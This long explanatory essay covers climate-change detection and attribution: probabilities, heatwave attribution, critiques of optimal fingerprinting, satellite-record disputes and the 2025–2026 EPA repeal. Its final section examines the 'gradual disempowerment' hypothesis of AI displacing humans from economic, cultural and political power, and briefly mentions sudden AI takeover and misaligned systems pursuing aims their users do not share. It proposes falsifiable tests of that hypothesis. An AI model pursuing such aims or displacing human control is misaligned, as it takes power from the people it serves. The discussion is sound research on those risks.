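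The figure of 0.9999 can't be compared directly with the IPCC's 95%, because the two apply to different claims. The IPCC's claim is that people were the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. Hannart and Naveau ask whether human influence was necessary and sufficient for a change they defined to distinguish the two simulated worlds as clearly as possible. Their figure also depends on the extreme tails of the simulated distributions, where errors in the model matter most. They calculate that inflating all the uncertainties by a factor of 2.4 would lower it to 0.95, and suggest that IPCC authors may have made a smaller allowance of this kind for unknown errors.

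Part of the gap may also be technical, because many earlier studies described the climate with the leading patterns of natural variability, where the noise is largest. When Hannart and Naveau restricted their analysis to ten such patterns, their result fell to 0.992.

### How much of today's warming is human

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, an annual update of the IPCC's main figures, gives these estimates for 2025, in °C above the 1850–1900 average:

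| | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 1.63 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Other human influences, such as particle pollution | −0.26 | −0.8 to 0.2 |
| All human influences | 1.37 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Sun and volcanoes | 0.04 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Observed warming | 1.39 | 1.26 to 1.52 |

The ranges for the causes are "likely" in the IPCC's terms, which means a probability of at least 66%. The range for the observations is "very likely", or at least 90%.

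The best estimate is therefore that people caused about 99% of the observed warming. Dividing the ends of the human range by the observed 1.39°C gives a share between about 80% and 120%. The share can exceed 100% because the planet might have cooled without people. The range for the net human influence is narrower than the range for greenhouse gases alone, because strong greenhouse warming combined with strong cooling from pollution fits the record almost as well as a weaker version of both.

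The gap between 1.37 and 1.39 °C is small mostly because internal variability happened to have little effect on 2025, so it does not show that the estimate is accurate to 0.02 °C. In 2024 the observed temperature was 0.15 °C above the human contribution, and in 2022 it was 0.06 °C below.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* averages the central estimates of three methods and gives a range wide enough to cover the 5–95% range of each. One method, a modern form of optimal fingerprinting, gives a higher rate of recent human-caused warming than the other two because its simulated signals still contain some internal variability, the problem that Allen and Stott addressed. The combined estimate of the rate is 0.27 °C per decade, with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C.

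### Attributing a single heatwave

After a deadly heatwave, people want to know whether climate change caused it. Researchers usually ask instead how much human influence has changed the probability of an event at least as severe. The National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016) treats the first question as badly posed, because most extreme events could have happened without human influence, although perhaps very rarely, and every event now takes place in a climate that people have changed.

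Suppose that a heatwave had a probability of 1 in 100 each year before the warming and has a probability of 1 in 25 now. Then

risk ratio = p₁/p₀ = 0.04/0.01 = 4

attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = 0.03/0.04 = 0.75

On average, three out of four such heatwaves today would not have happened without human-caused warming, though nobody can tell which ones. This fraction, called the attributable fraction, is also the probability that human influence was necessary. The probability that it was sufficient is only 3%, because a heatwave like this also needs unusual weather, such as high pressure that stays in place for weeks.

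The attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 1, as the National Academies report points out. If the heatwave almost never occurs without the high pressure, the fraction for the high pressure is close to 1, even if the fraction for climate change is 0.75. A fraction of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that climate change is responsible for 75% of the heatwave and the weather for the other 25%. The report also warns against confusing the fraction with confidence in the result. A fraction of 0.8 is weak evidence if its uncertainty range runs from 0.1 to 0.95.

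Two studies of the same event can reach conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that the Russian heatwave of 2010 was largely natural, because the temperatures were far above anything the long-term trend could explain. Another found a significant human contribution, because a small rise in average temperature had made it much more likely that a given threshold would be passed. In a model analysis reproduced in the National Academies report, July heat like that of 2010 was a 1-in-99-year event in the climate of the 1960s and a 1-in-33-year event in that of the 2000s. That is a risk ratio of 3, even though warming added only a small part of the excess heat. A farmer whose crop fails above a certain temperature needs to know how much more often that temperature is reached, while an engineer designing for a once-in-a-century heatwave needs to know how much hotter such a heatwave has become.

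Researchers can estimate p₀ from simulations of a world without human influence or from observations. *On the attribution of weather events to climate change* (2023) describes an observational method used by World Weather Attribution (WWA), a group that studies extreme events soon after they happen. The analyst fits a statistical distribution for extremes to the local record, lets it shift with global average temperature, and calculates the probability of the event at today's global temperature and at that of an earlier climate. Interpreting the difference as a human effect assumes that nothing else affecting local extremes changed as the globe warmed. If a city grew around a weather station, for example, the method would count the city's effect as climate change too.

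### The 2025 tally and the selection of events

World Weather Attribution (WWA) studied 22 extreme events of 2025 in depth. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, it concluded that climate change had made 17 of them more severe or more likely. RTÉ reports that the other five results were inconclusive, mostly because of missing weather data and the limits of climate models. Daily Sabah's *Extreme weather in 2025 intensified by climate change* reports that all five involved extreme rainfall. In *Unequal evidence and impacts, limits to adaptation* (2025), WWA explains that many of its rainfall studies concerned the Global South, where observations are sparse and researchers rely on models developed mainly for the Global North. An inconclusive result in that region is therefore only weak evidence that climate change had no effect.

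WWA chose the 22 events from a list of 157 that had done enough harm to qualify, for example by killing more than 100 people. The 22 are not a random sample of the year's extreme weather, so the 17 positive results don't show that climate change worsened about 77% of it. Floods and heatwaves each account for 49 of the 157 events. If WWA had studied more heatwaves and fewer floods, the share of positive results would probably have been higher, even with the same climate.

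The same problem affects the whole field. Carbon Brief's *The evolving science of extreme weather attribution* finds that climate change made three-quarters of the extremes in all published studies more intense or more likely. The Breakthrough Institute's *Do Climate Attribution Studies Tell the Full Story?* argues that a cascade of selection effects biases this body of work. That is a fair criticism of the totals, but it does not show that any particular study is wrong.

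Selection can also distort a single study, because an extreme event prompts the analysis. *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution* (Miralles and Davison, 2023) compares this to stopping an experiment at a time that depends on the data. Including the event in the record tends to make it look too common, while leaving it out tends to make it look too rare. In the paper's simulations, a method that accounts for the stopping rule gave much better estimates of the level that extremes reach once in 200 years. These results concern how rare an event is, and some of the error may cancel when the analyst divides one probability by another.

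Choosing which region to study after the event causes a similar problem. If 50 independent regions each have a 1-in-100 chance of a heatwave of a given severity every year, at least one of them will have it in about 40% of years. An analyst who considers only the region where it happened will find the event more surprising than it was.

Researchers could reduce these biases by setting a rule in advance for which events to study. But a rule based on disasters would still leave out disasters that warming prevented, such as cold spells that never happened. Only three of WWA's 157 events were cold spells.

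## Which criticisms of the method held, and how the verdict changed

The IPCC's conclusions about human influence rest largely on the methods described so far, which critics have attacked since the mid-1990s. Some objections were correct and changed how researchers work, while others failed or made little difference to the result.

### The verdicts from 1990 to 2021

| Assessment | Main conclusion about human influence |
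|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection from observations is "not likely for a decade or more" |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" |
| 2001 | People caused most of the warming of the past 50 years (likely, at least 66%) |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century (very likely, over 90%) |
| 2013 | People caused more than half of the warming from 1951 to 2010 (extremely likely, at least 95%) |
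| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that people have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

The 1990 statement, which Santer (2021) quoted in a talk on climate science for the courts, was about *unequivocal* detection. The IPCC announced its first positive finding just five years later, but the two statements are compatible because the later one used a weaker standard, the "balance of evidence".

Accounting for sulphate pollution did much to change the verdict in 1995. Models that included only greenhouse gases predicted more warming than thermometers showed. Sulphate particles, which form when people burn fuels that contain sulphur, reflect sunlight and cool the surface, mostly near the industrial regions of the northern hemisphere. When modellers included them, the predicted warming was smaller and its geographic pattern matched the observations better. Fingerprint studies could test this explanation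 because the cooling had to appear in particular places. Without that test, modellers could easily have used a poorly measured cooling effect to excuse any missing warming.

The 1995 conclusion rested on a limited number of studies, most of them about temperature, according to *Estudo faz alerta*, an article in the Brazilian newspaper Correio do Estado. Santer now says that critics who called the case a house of cards might have had a point 30 years ago, but no longer do.

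In 2001 the IPCC stated the size of the human contribution for the first time. Santer and Wigley attribute this step to better estimates of natural variability, better reconstructions of the past thousand years, continued warming, refined fingerprint methods and a wider range of model results. By 2007 researchers had also found human influence in the oceans, on individual continents and in extreme temperatures, and had largely resolved a conflict with satellite data. The 2013 report drew on longer records and newer models.

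The claims of 2001, 2007 and 2013 are similar enough that we can compare their probabilities. In 2021, after another decade of warming, the IPCC was certain that people have warmed the planet. This is easier to establish than the claim that they caused most of the warming. The IPCC estimated the human contribution by 2010–2019 at 1.07 °C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C, compared with an observed warming of 1.06 °C.

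Governments agreed on the UN climate convention in May 1992, three years before the IPCC reported a discernible human influence on the climate. The convention provides that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage, but it set no binding limits on emissions. Governments first agreed on binding limits at Kyoto in 1997, after the IPCC's finding, though nobody can show that the finding led them to do so.

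### The attack on the 1995 chapter

Santer was the lead author of the chapter behind the 1995 conclusion. Grist's *Climate scene investigator* (2010) reports that this made him a target, first for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on emissions. The main charge came in June 1996, when the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, alleged in the Wall Street Journal that more than 15 sections were changed or deleted after the contributing scientists had accepted the text. He said the changes removed doubts about human influence.

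Santer had revised the chapter. He and about 40 other scientists replied that he had done so in response to comments from governments and reviewers, including some made at an IPCC meeting in Madrid in November 1995, and that the IPCC's rules required this. The published chapter still discussed the uncertainty in natural variability at length. The IPCC's leaders confirmed that he had followed the procedure.

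The charge of misconduct therefore failed, but outsiders could see that sentences had been removed and could not easily find out why. The IPCC now appoints review editors, who check how authors deal with comments, and publishes the comments with the authors' replies.

Patrick Michaels and Paul Knappenberger raised a better objection later in 1996. They argued that the match with the models in an influential fingerprint study by Santer and others depended heavily on the years of weather balloon data it used, 1963 to 1987. More data could test this objection. The 2019 satellite test used all 40 years of a different record and still found the fingerprint.

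### When satellites and models disagreed

In the 1990s, satellite data seemed to contradict the models. Theory and models imply that the troposphere should warm at least as fast as the surface, especially in the tropics. But in the UAH dataset, which John Christy and Roy Spencer produced, the lower troposphere cooled by 0.05 °C per decade between 1979 and 1995, while thermometers showed the surface warming. If those data were right, the models had a serious error.

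In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel found that the data had not been corrected for drag from the thin upper atmosphere, which was lowering the satellites' orbits. Christy and Spencer isolated the lower troposphere by comparing nearly vertical views with views further to the side. As a satellite sank, the angles of its side views changed in a way that looked like cooling. Correcting for this changed the trend to a warming of 0.07 °C per decade.

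The satellites also passed over each place at a slightly different hour from one year to the next, so the daily cycle of warming and cooling could distort the long-term temperature trend. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz showed that UAH's correction for this drift had the wrong sign in the tropics. Christy and Spencer accepted the finding, and fixing the mistake raised their global trend by about 0.035 °C per decade, or roughly 40%.

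The models had errors too. After 2000 the troposphere warmed more slowly in the satellite data than in the average model. Part of the gap was chance, since a natural swing in the Pacific held temperatures down. But modellers had also given their simulations the wrong forcings, leaving out a series of moderate volcanic eruptions and assuming a stronger sun than the real one. In 2021 the IPCC still judged, with medium confidence, that most models overestimate warming in the tropical upper troposphere.

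Neither the data nor the models deserved automatic trust in this dispute. If only one group had processed the satellite measurements, it might have missed its own mistakes for much longer. Because of the dispute, researchers now produce many plausible versions of one observational record and test whether they can detect a fingerprint in all of them.

### Models as the source of both signal and noise

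Climate models supply both the pattern that analysts look for and the natural variability against which they judge it. Critics call this circular, and they are partly right. The test can still fail, because a model cannot make its predicted pattern appear in the observations, and the scaling factor can come out at zero. Analysts also estimate natural variability from control runs, which hold greenhouse gases constant, so a model's assumptions about the effect of those gases do not directly enter the estimate. But if most models understate slow natural swings, the results of every test that relies on them will look more certain than they are.

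Sippel and colleagues (2021) examined how much this matters. In most models, natural variability is so small compared with the observed warming trend that chance is an extremely unlikely explanation. In some "high-variability" models, however, the trend is only about twice the standard deviation of natural trends, so internal variability is a highly unlikely but not completely implausible explanation for a substantial part of the warming. They therefore built a fingerprint that works across models with very different natural variability. It still detected the warming when they doubled the variability on timescales of decades.

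A more recent preprint, *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026), estimates the mismatch between simulated and real variability from the data. In most regions it covers, the models overstated natural variability, which makes a human signal harder to detect. Correcting for this narrowed the intervals. The global interval for the human scaling factor then lay entirely above 1, so the models had understated the human effect.

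A related worry is that two series that both rise over time will seem related even if they are unconnected. The nurse's son has grown taller while her drive has grown longer, and a regression of one on the other would seem to show a strong relationship. If two series are really connected, however, the gap between them keeps returning to the same level. *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?* (Cummins, Stephenson and Stott, 2022) found such a gap between observed global temperature and simulations from 13 models, and concluded that the attribution of global warming is very likely not a coincidence of trends. The paper also developed a way to estimate the uncertainty without control runs, which avoids half of the circularity.

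Some researchers no longer use simulated noise. According to the German science news service idw, a study at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology found that about 45 years of satellite observations are enough to demonstrate human-caused warming in most regions from measurements alone. The signal is not yet clear in parts of the Southern Ocean and the subpolar North Atlantic. The study also found that models often underestimate how long the signal takes to emerge in a given region, which supports the critics on one point.

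### Confidence intervals that were too narrow

Statisticians who criticized the confidence intervals had a stronger case. A 90% interval should contain the true value in 90% of studies. If it does so less often, which statisticians call under-coverage, the researchers are claiming more certainty than they have.

The main cause is the limited length of control runs. Suppose an analyst describes the climate with ten patterns and uses the same 33 periods from a 1,000-year control run both to choose her weights and to calculate her interval. The interval's width will be roughly this fraction of what it should be:

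(33 − 10 + 1) / 33 = 0.73

Her 90% interval will contain the true scaling factor only about 76% of the time with ten patterns, and only about half the time with 20.

Using a second, independent sample of noise, as careful researchers did from the start, brings the coverage back to about 89% in this simple case, but it does not solve the problem when the predicted signals are also noisy. *Bayesian Quantification of Covariance Matrix Estimation Uncertainty in Optimal Fingerprinting* (Baugh and McKinnon, 2022) cites a 2019 study by DelSole and colleagues that found biased intervals even with total least squares, the method meant to handle noisy signals. DelSole and colleagues proposed correcting the intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Uncertainty in optimal fingerprinting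 is underestimated*.

Baugh and McKinnon treated the covariance matrix as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the scaling factor. In tests on climate models, their intervals contained the true value more reliably than the usual ones. In the real temperature record, they detected human-caused warming with more confidence than the older approach, and their result depended less on which climate model they used.

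*Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution* (2025) tested repairs to the method in simulations designed to resemble studies of global temperature. Two methods with recalibrated intervals still produced 95% intervals that were too narrow. A new method produced intervals that contained the true value close to 95% of the time in nearly all the settings tested.

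This criticism changed the statistical methods but not the main conclusion. In *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations*, Li, Wang and colleagues again found a human effect on global temperature after improving the intervals. An interval of 0.8 to 1.2 would have to be five times as wide to include zero. An interval of 0.1 to 1.9, which a study of a small region might produce, would include zero if it were about 12% wider. Older regional results that barely passed the test therefore deserve more doubt than the global one.

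### McKitrick's critique

The economist Ross McKitrick went further, publishing a critique in *Climate Dynamics* in 2021 of the regression and residual check that Allen and Tett introduced in 1999. In *The IPCC's attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed*, a version for general readers, McKitrick (2021) called the method's results "unreliable and largely meaningless".

Allen and Tett had relied on the Gauss–Markov theorem, which gives the conditions under which a regression's estimates are right on average and as precise as possible. McKitrick pointed out that they had omitted one of these conditions, that the errors must average zero whatever the values of the predicted signals. This condition fails if the analyst leaves out a cause whose effects resemble one of the signals, like the ozone loss in the invented example of the sun and greenhouse gases.

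The residual check might not reveal the mistake. McKitrick objected that Allen and Tett never defined exactly what the check tests, or how often it would detect a bad model. He constructed a case in which the simulated noise is slightly larger than the residuals everywhere, so the check always passes even though the scaling factors are wrong.

McKitrick's third argument was that researchers cannot properly test whether greenhouse gases have no effect if they estimate the noise from models that assume a large effect. This repeats the circularity criticism, and the same partial answer applies, because control runs hold greenhouse gases constant.

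In *Climate attribution method overstates fingerprints of external forcing* (2023), McKitrick reports that Allen replied briefly on the website of the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group critical of climate policy. By late 2023, he adds, Allen and Tett had not submitted a reply to the journal, though others had. In *A Review on the Optimal Fingerprinting Approach in Climate Change Studies* (2022), Chen, Chen and Mu found that the method holds up against much of the criticism if the control run is independent of the observations and gives an estimate of the real noise that approaches the true value as the simulated data accumulate. McKitrick, who refereed the paper for Climate Dynamics, considers it only a partial response.

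The first condition is easy to accept, since a control run does not reproduce the actual weather of the past century. The second is harder to meet, because more simulation does not help if the model's variability is wrong. Chen and colleagues showed which conditions the method requires but did not settle whether today's models meet them.

McKitrick was right about the theorem and largely right about the residual check, but his conclusion is too strong. Allen and Tett did not prove that their estimates are unbiased, but that does not mean the estimates are badly biased. *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports simulations in which several versions of the method had average errors of about 0.01 or less in the scaling factor. The simulations contained no hidden cause, so they cannot rule one out in the real climate. However, McKitrick did not identify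 such a cause, which would have to warm the troposphere, cool the upper stratosphere, grow at about the same time as greenhouse gases and have escaped measurement.

Physicists have also objected to the method. *Improving Optimal Fingerprinting Methods Requires a Viewpoint beyond Statistical Science* (2024) questions the assumptions that the climate responds to each cause in proportion to its strength, that causes do not interact, and that they leave natural variability unchanged. The last assumption could fail if, for example, losing sea ice changes how much Arctic temperatures fluctuate. All three assumptions work well for global temperature but may not for abrupt changes, and better statistics alone will not fix them.

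### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science that questioned fingerprinting. Christy, Spencer and McKitrick were three of its five authors, so the old disputes over satellites and regression were now part of a government document. The University of East Anglia, where Santer is an honorary professor, notes that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed on the same day to reverse its 2009 *endangerment finding*, which determined that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* explains that the federal government's authority to regulate greenhouse gas emissions depends on this finding.

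One claim in the Department of Energy's review concerned the lowest part of the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 20 kilometres up, which has cooled much less in this century than before. This would look like a failed prediction if carbon dioxide were the only influence there. Santer and colleagues point out that ozone loss caused part of the earlier cooling, and that ozone has begun to recover since governments restricted the responsible chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. Higher up, where carbon dioxide has a stronger effect, the cooling continued. Current models reproduce both developments, so the slowdown fits the theory once researchers include all the known causes. Scientists can test this explanation because they measure the ozone recovery separately from the temperature.

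A National Academies assessment in September 2025 also concluded that the evidence behind the 2009 finding had strengthened. Santer and four colleagues then expanded on their contribution to that assessment in *Fingerprint Evidence for Human Effects on Climate*, published in *Earth's Future* in October 2026. The American Geophysical Union, which publishes the journal, announced the review in *Scientists reaffirm 'incontrovertible' evidence of human influence on climate* (2026).

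The Brighter Side of News' *Climate change models and measurements provide clear evidence of human influence* summarises the newer evidence. Researchers have found human fingerprints in ocean salinity, snow cover, drought and the seasonal cycle of temperature. The upper ocean has warmed in all major basins at once, whereas natural variability tends to warm some basins and cool others. Satellite records of the stratosphere between about 25 and 50 kilometres make the human signal easier to separate from natural variability. The ten warmest years in several surface temperature records have all come since 2009.

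Santer and several of his co-authors helped develop these methods, so their review is not an outside assessment, and it collects published studies rather than running a new test. The variety of the evidence is more persuasive than the review's word "incontrovertible", because an error in a satellite's orbit could distort one temperature record but could not also make the oceans saltier where models predict it. However, the studies are not fully independent, because many use the same climate models.

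The EPA completed the repeal of its endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, eight months before the review appeared. It also repealed the greenhouse gas standards for highway vehicles and engines that depended on the finding, but kept its rules on traditional air pollutants. Fingerprint studies can show that people have warmed the climate, but judging whether the warming endangers Americans requires further evidence about heat, crops, disease and floods.

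Whether the EPA may regulate greenhouse gases depends on the Clean Air Act, which gives the agency its powers. In its 2025 proposal, the EPA argued mainly that this law does not authorise vehicle standards aimed at global climate change. A court could accept every fingerprint study and still agree with the agency. It could also overturn the repeal for a legal error without ruling on the science.

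## Writing a structural AI risk as a testable claim

When other scientists found errors in the satellite temperature record, John Christy and Roy Spencer had to revise the trend they had published. Disputes about gradual disempowerment rarely lead to such a revision, because nobody has published a trend to correct. To test the hypothesis, we first have to separate the claims it contains.

### The chain of causes

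Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state that lives on income tax needs citizens who earn, and a company needs staff who turn up. People can withhold their work, which gives them some power even where their votes count for little. The rest of the argument goes in steps:

1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people in more and more roles, including management, art and companionship.
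2. Companies, agencies and audiences switch to AI one at a time, because those that refuse fall behind. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen.
3. Institutions need people less, so people have less to bargain with.
4. Institutions gradually stop adjusting to what people want.
5. Losses in the economy, culture and the state speed each other up until people cannot reverse them.

The fifth step works through particular links. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has little reason to protect their representation. AI also gives that state more influence over culture and behaviour, which makes it harder for citizens to organise and win laws that protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues think the result would be global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to human extinction. They add that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough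 to prevent it.

Each step in the chain needs its own evidence. A survey showing that most companies use AI supports the second step but doesn't establish the fourth, much as the Keeling curve didn't establish whether the planet was warming. A long chain is also less probable than its individual steps suggest. If each of the five steps had an 80% probability given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a probability of only 33%.

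The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens' work. The comparison is suggestive, but these states differ from others in many ways besides their source of income.

### What the critics dispute

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or autonomy often organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier groups. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China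 to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

These examples show that people resist new technology, but not that they can stop it. Jedlička himself says the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers back. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance can succeed once employers and the state no longer need the people who resist.

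*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that humans as a whole would lose economic power. It argues that AI could invest capital for the people who own it, and governments could tax whatever AI earns. People with money would still decide which films and books to pay for. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would see their own loss of power coming and have strong reasons to prevent it. The post concludes that a small group of people gaining power over everyone else is more likely, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their users do not share.

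In replies below the post, people who co-wrote the disempowerment paper point out that property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them, and that culture shapes what consumers want. They also argue that formal power can become empty. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how it does so.

Another commenter answers that English kings lost their power through open conflict. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne in a revolt. If AI takes power from people in the same way, we should expect open conflict too, as Jedlička does.

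The post describes a different outcome that some indicators would miss. Average influence across the whole population could stay level while a few thousand owners gained what everyone else lost, so a testable claim has to specify whose influence it concerns.

### Can the hypothesis fail?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the harsher charge that some arguments about AI catastrophe cannot be proved wrong. They have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They criticize Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI trained with methods like today's will develop alien aims and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* does not discuss gradual disempowerment.

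Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory about superintelligent AI also make predictions about earlier systems, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not demand evidence from a superintelligent AI, which does not yet exist. They also complain that whenever new evidence seems to contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, the two say their theory was compatible with it all along.

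Gradual disempowerment does better on the first point, because it predicts that people will lose influence while AI is still developing. The second complaint could apply to it, since Kulveit and colleagues describe both futures where living standards rise and futures where they fall. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader quotes someone's description of the hypothesis as "indefinite pessimism". A co-author of the paper calls this a fair criticism, because it is unclear what could make anyone happy about the long-term future, even in principle.

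Defenders of such arguments reply that an unprecedented danger may offer few early tests. In a passage Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people can test their theories only "before the gap" between AI they can still control and AI that could kill them all, but the theories have to hold after it. The same co-author compares gradual disempowerment to playing a chess master, where you can predict that you will lose without predicting how.

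The reply is correct that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it yet. But if a theory and its rivals predict the same observations for the next ten years, those observations will not change the odds between them. Someone who gave the theory a 10% probability at the start should still give it 10% at the end. Ten quiet years should therefore neither reassure anyone nor make them highly confident in the theory. The chess comparison is weaker, because masters have beaten amateurs in many recorded games, while nobody has seen a civilisation replace its people with machines.

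This reply also defends gradual disempowerment less well than it defends sudden takeover, because in a gradual process people should lose influence for some time before the end. However, the blogger thezvi notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" is relative to the usual scenario of sudden takeover, and that the process might not take many years.

### How little researchers have measured

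*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI might harm the way people get information. Just over a third warned that it could undermine democratic decisions. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and they mostly tested whether people could recognise AI-made material, whether they were confident that they could, or whether the material affected their memory. All nine were one-off laboratory experiments, so none could show changes in a society.

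The small number does not mean that the harms are small, because 30 of the 86 publications appeared in 2024 and researchers had had little time to collect long records. The review covers harms to information, which are only part of the disempowerment hypothesis.

The Carnegie Endowment then brought together sixteen investigators and researchers, who arrived at four questions that any such study has to answer:

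- How can researchers reliably tell that AI produced something?
- What is the baseline?
- Is the system fairly controlled, like a hospital, or sprawling, like a democracy?
- What else influences the system, and how can the study account for it?

Lai and colleagues call the first question detection, but its counterpart in climate science is measuring the forcing. The nurse could count the occupied houses on the new estate, but a researcher often cannot count the AI-written articles in a newspaper. For six of the seven problems the workshop discussed, research depended on recognising AI-made material.

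Establishing a baseline can be just as difficult. To find out whether fabricated papers are eroding trust in science, researchers would need one baseline for unreliable papers before AI and another for public trust. A hospital can record when its doctors use AI and compare their patients' outcomes, but a democracy has far more variables to track. Freedom House, an organisation that rates political freedom, uses 25 separate factors for each country.

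The four questions leave out the size of the expected change. Researchers may find a change, but without a prediction of its size, they cannot tell whether it is too small to fit the theory they are testing.

### Three claims in test form

The claims below are illustrations, and Kulveit and colleagues have not endorsed any of them. The starting levels, rates and thresholds are invented, except that the US labour share has been near 60%.

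| | Economic | Cultural | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of output that pays for labour | Share of leisure screen time that people call well spent the next day | Share of proposals with majority support that become law within two years |
| Population | The United States | Adults in Britain | Ten democracies where taxes on wages shrink most as a share of revenue, compared with ten where they shrink least |
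| Direction and rate | Down 1 percentage point a year, from 60% to 54% | Down 2 points a year, from 60% to 50% | Down 1 point a year in the first ten, from 40% to 30%, and no change in the others |
| Date | 2026 to 2032 | 2027 to 2032 | 2027 to 2037 |
| Strongest rival cause | Large companies gaining market power | Recommendation software that favours whatever holds attention | Polarised parties that block each other's laws |
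| Result against the claim | 58% or more in 2032 | 57% or more in 2032 | The share falls less than 3 points further in the first ten than in the others |

Each claim also needs a condition about AI. The economic claim might apply only if AI does at least a fifth of the work that people were paid to do in 2026. Without this condition, slow progress in AI would look like evidence that replacing people does no harm. If the condition isn't met, the test is void, but a forecaster whose tests are repeatedly void has been wrong about the speed of AI.

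The economic claim runs from 2026 to 2032 because, by the trend formula used earlier for temperature, a fall in the labour share of 1 point a year would reach three times its standard error with seven yearly values. A fall of 0.2 points a year would need about 20. Both figures assume that the labour share has yearly noise with a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5 between one year and the next. The forecaster should say in advance that a result between 54% and 58% would be inconclusive.

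If AI is lowering the labour share, the share should fall most in industries where AI has replaced the most people. Growing market power would also lower it in industries that use little AI. Even if the prediction clearly came true, it would support only the first three steps of the chain, because people might live comfortably on capital income, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. To test that possibility, researchers could also track the total income of the poorer 90% of households, including dividends and government payments. If that income held up while wages collapsed, most people would have lost their bargaining power as workers but kept their power as consumers.

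The hypothesis predicts that culture will serve people less well once AI makes most of it. According to the post, paying customers should prevent this. Asking people the next day what they valued helps separate that from what held their attention. The forecaster must also decide at the start whether recommendation software counts as AI, since it was steering people's attention before generative AI became common. If it doesn't count, the decline should be steepest where AI-made material spreads fastest.

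One objection to the survey is that culture shapes preferences. If people come to like whatever AI gives them, they may call their time well spent while their culture changes in ways they would once have rejected. Accepting the survey in 2027 and rejecting it in 2032 would make the claim impossible to refute, so a defender who believes preferences will shift this way should choose a different measure beforehand. For example, researchers could randomly assign some people to three months of human-made material and then ask which they prefer.

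**The political claim** tests the fourth step most directly. If states listen to citizens because they need citizens' work, governments should become less responsive where wage taxes bring in a smaller share of revenue. Polarisation could make any parliament less responsive, but there is no obvious reason for that effect to vary with the source of a state's revenue.

Suppose each group of countries produces 400 popular proposals in a period before the change and another 400 at the end. If the claim is true, sampling noise would still produce a difference of less than 3 points about 7% of the time. If the source of revenue has no effect, a difference that small would occur about 73% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely would lower the probability of the claim from 50% to 9% after seeing such a result. In practice the test would be weaker, because proposals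 before the same parliament often succeed or fail together.

All three claims need records from before AI could have had much effect. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether civilisation was still organised around human flourishing when AI arrived, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before. If government responsiveness was already falling by half a point a year before AI, only half of a later fall of 1 point a year could be new. Comparing the two groups of countries removes the effect of an older decline if it affects both equally.

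### A prediction on which the two accounts differ

The three claims above do not test Jedlička's objection, because his account also accepts that people may lose wages or influence for a time. The two accounts differ more clearly in what they imply about the places AI affects most.

In an invented example, researchers could rank the 50 US states by the share of workers that AI displaces between 2027 and 2029. At the end of 2035, they would count the laws and union contracts added in each state since 2026 that limit the replacement of people and are still enforced. If losing work weakens people's power to resist, the ten hardest-hit states should have added fewer of these limits than the ten least affected, but if displacement mobilises people successfully, they should have added more.

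The strongest rival explanation is each state's existing politics. A state with powerful unions might add limits even if it lost few jobs, so researchers would have to compare states with similar records before 2027. They should also leave out protests that change nothing, because both explanations allow for them. The late date matters because displaced workers can still vote, so a defender of the hypothesis could expect some early victories that do not last.

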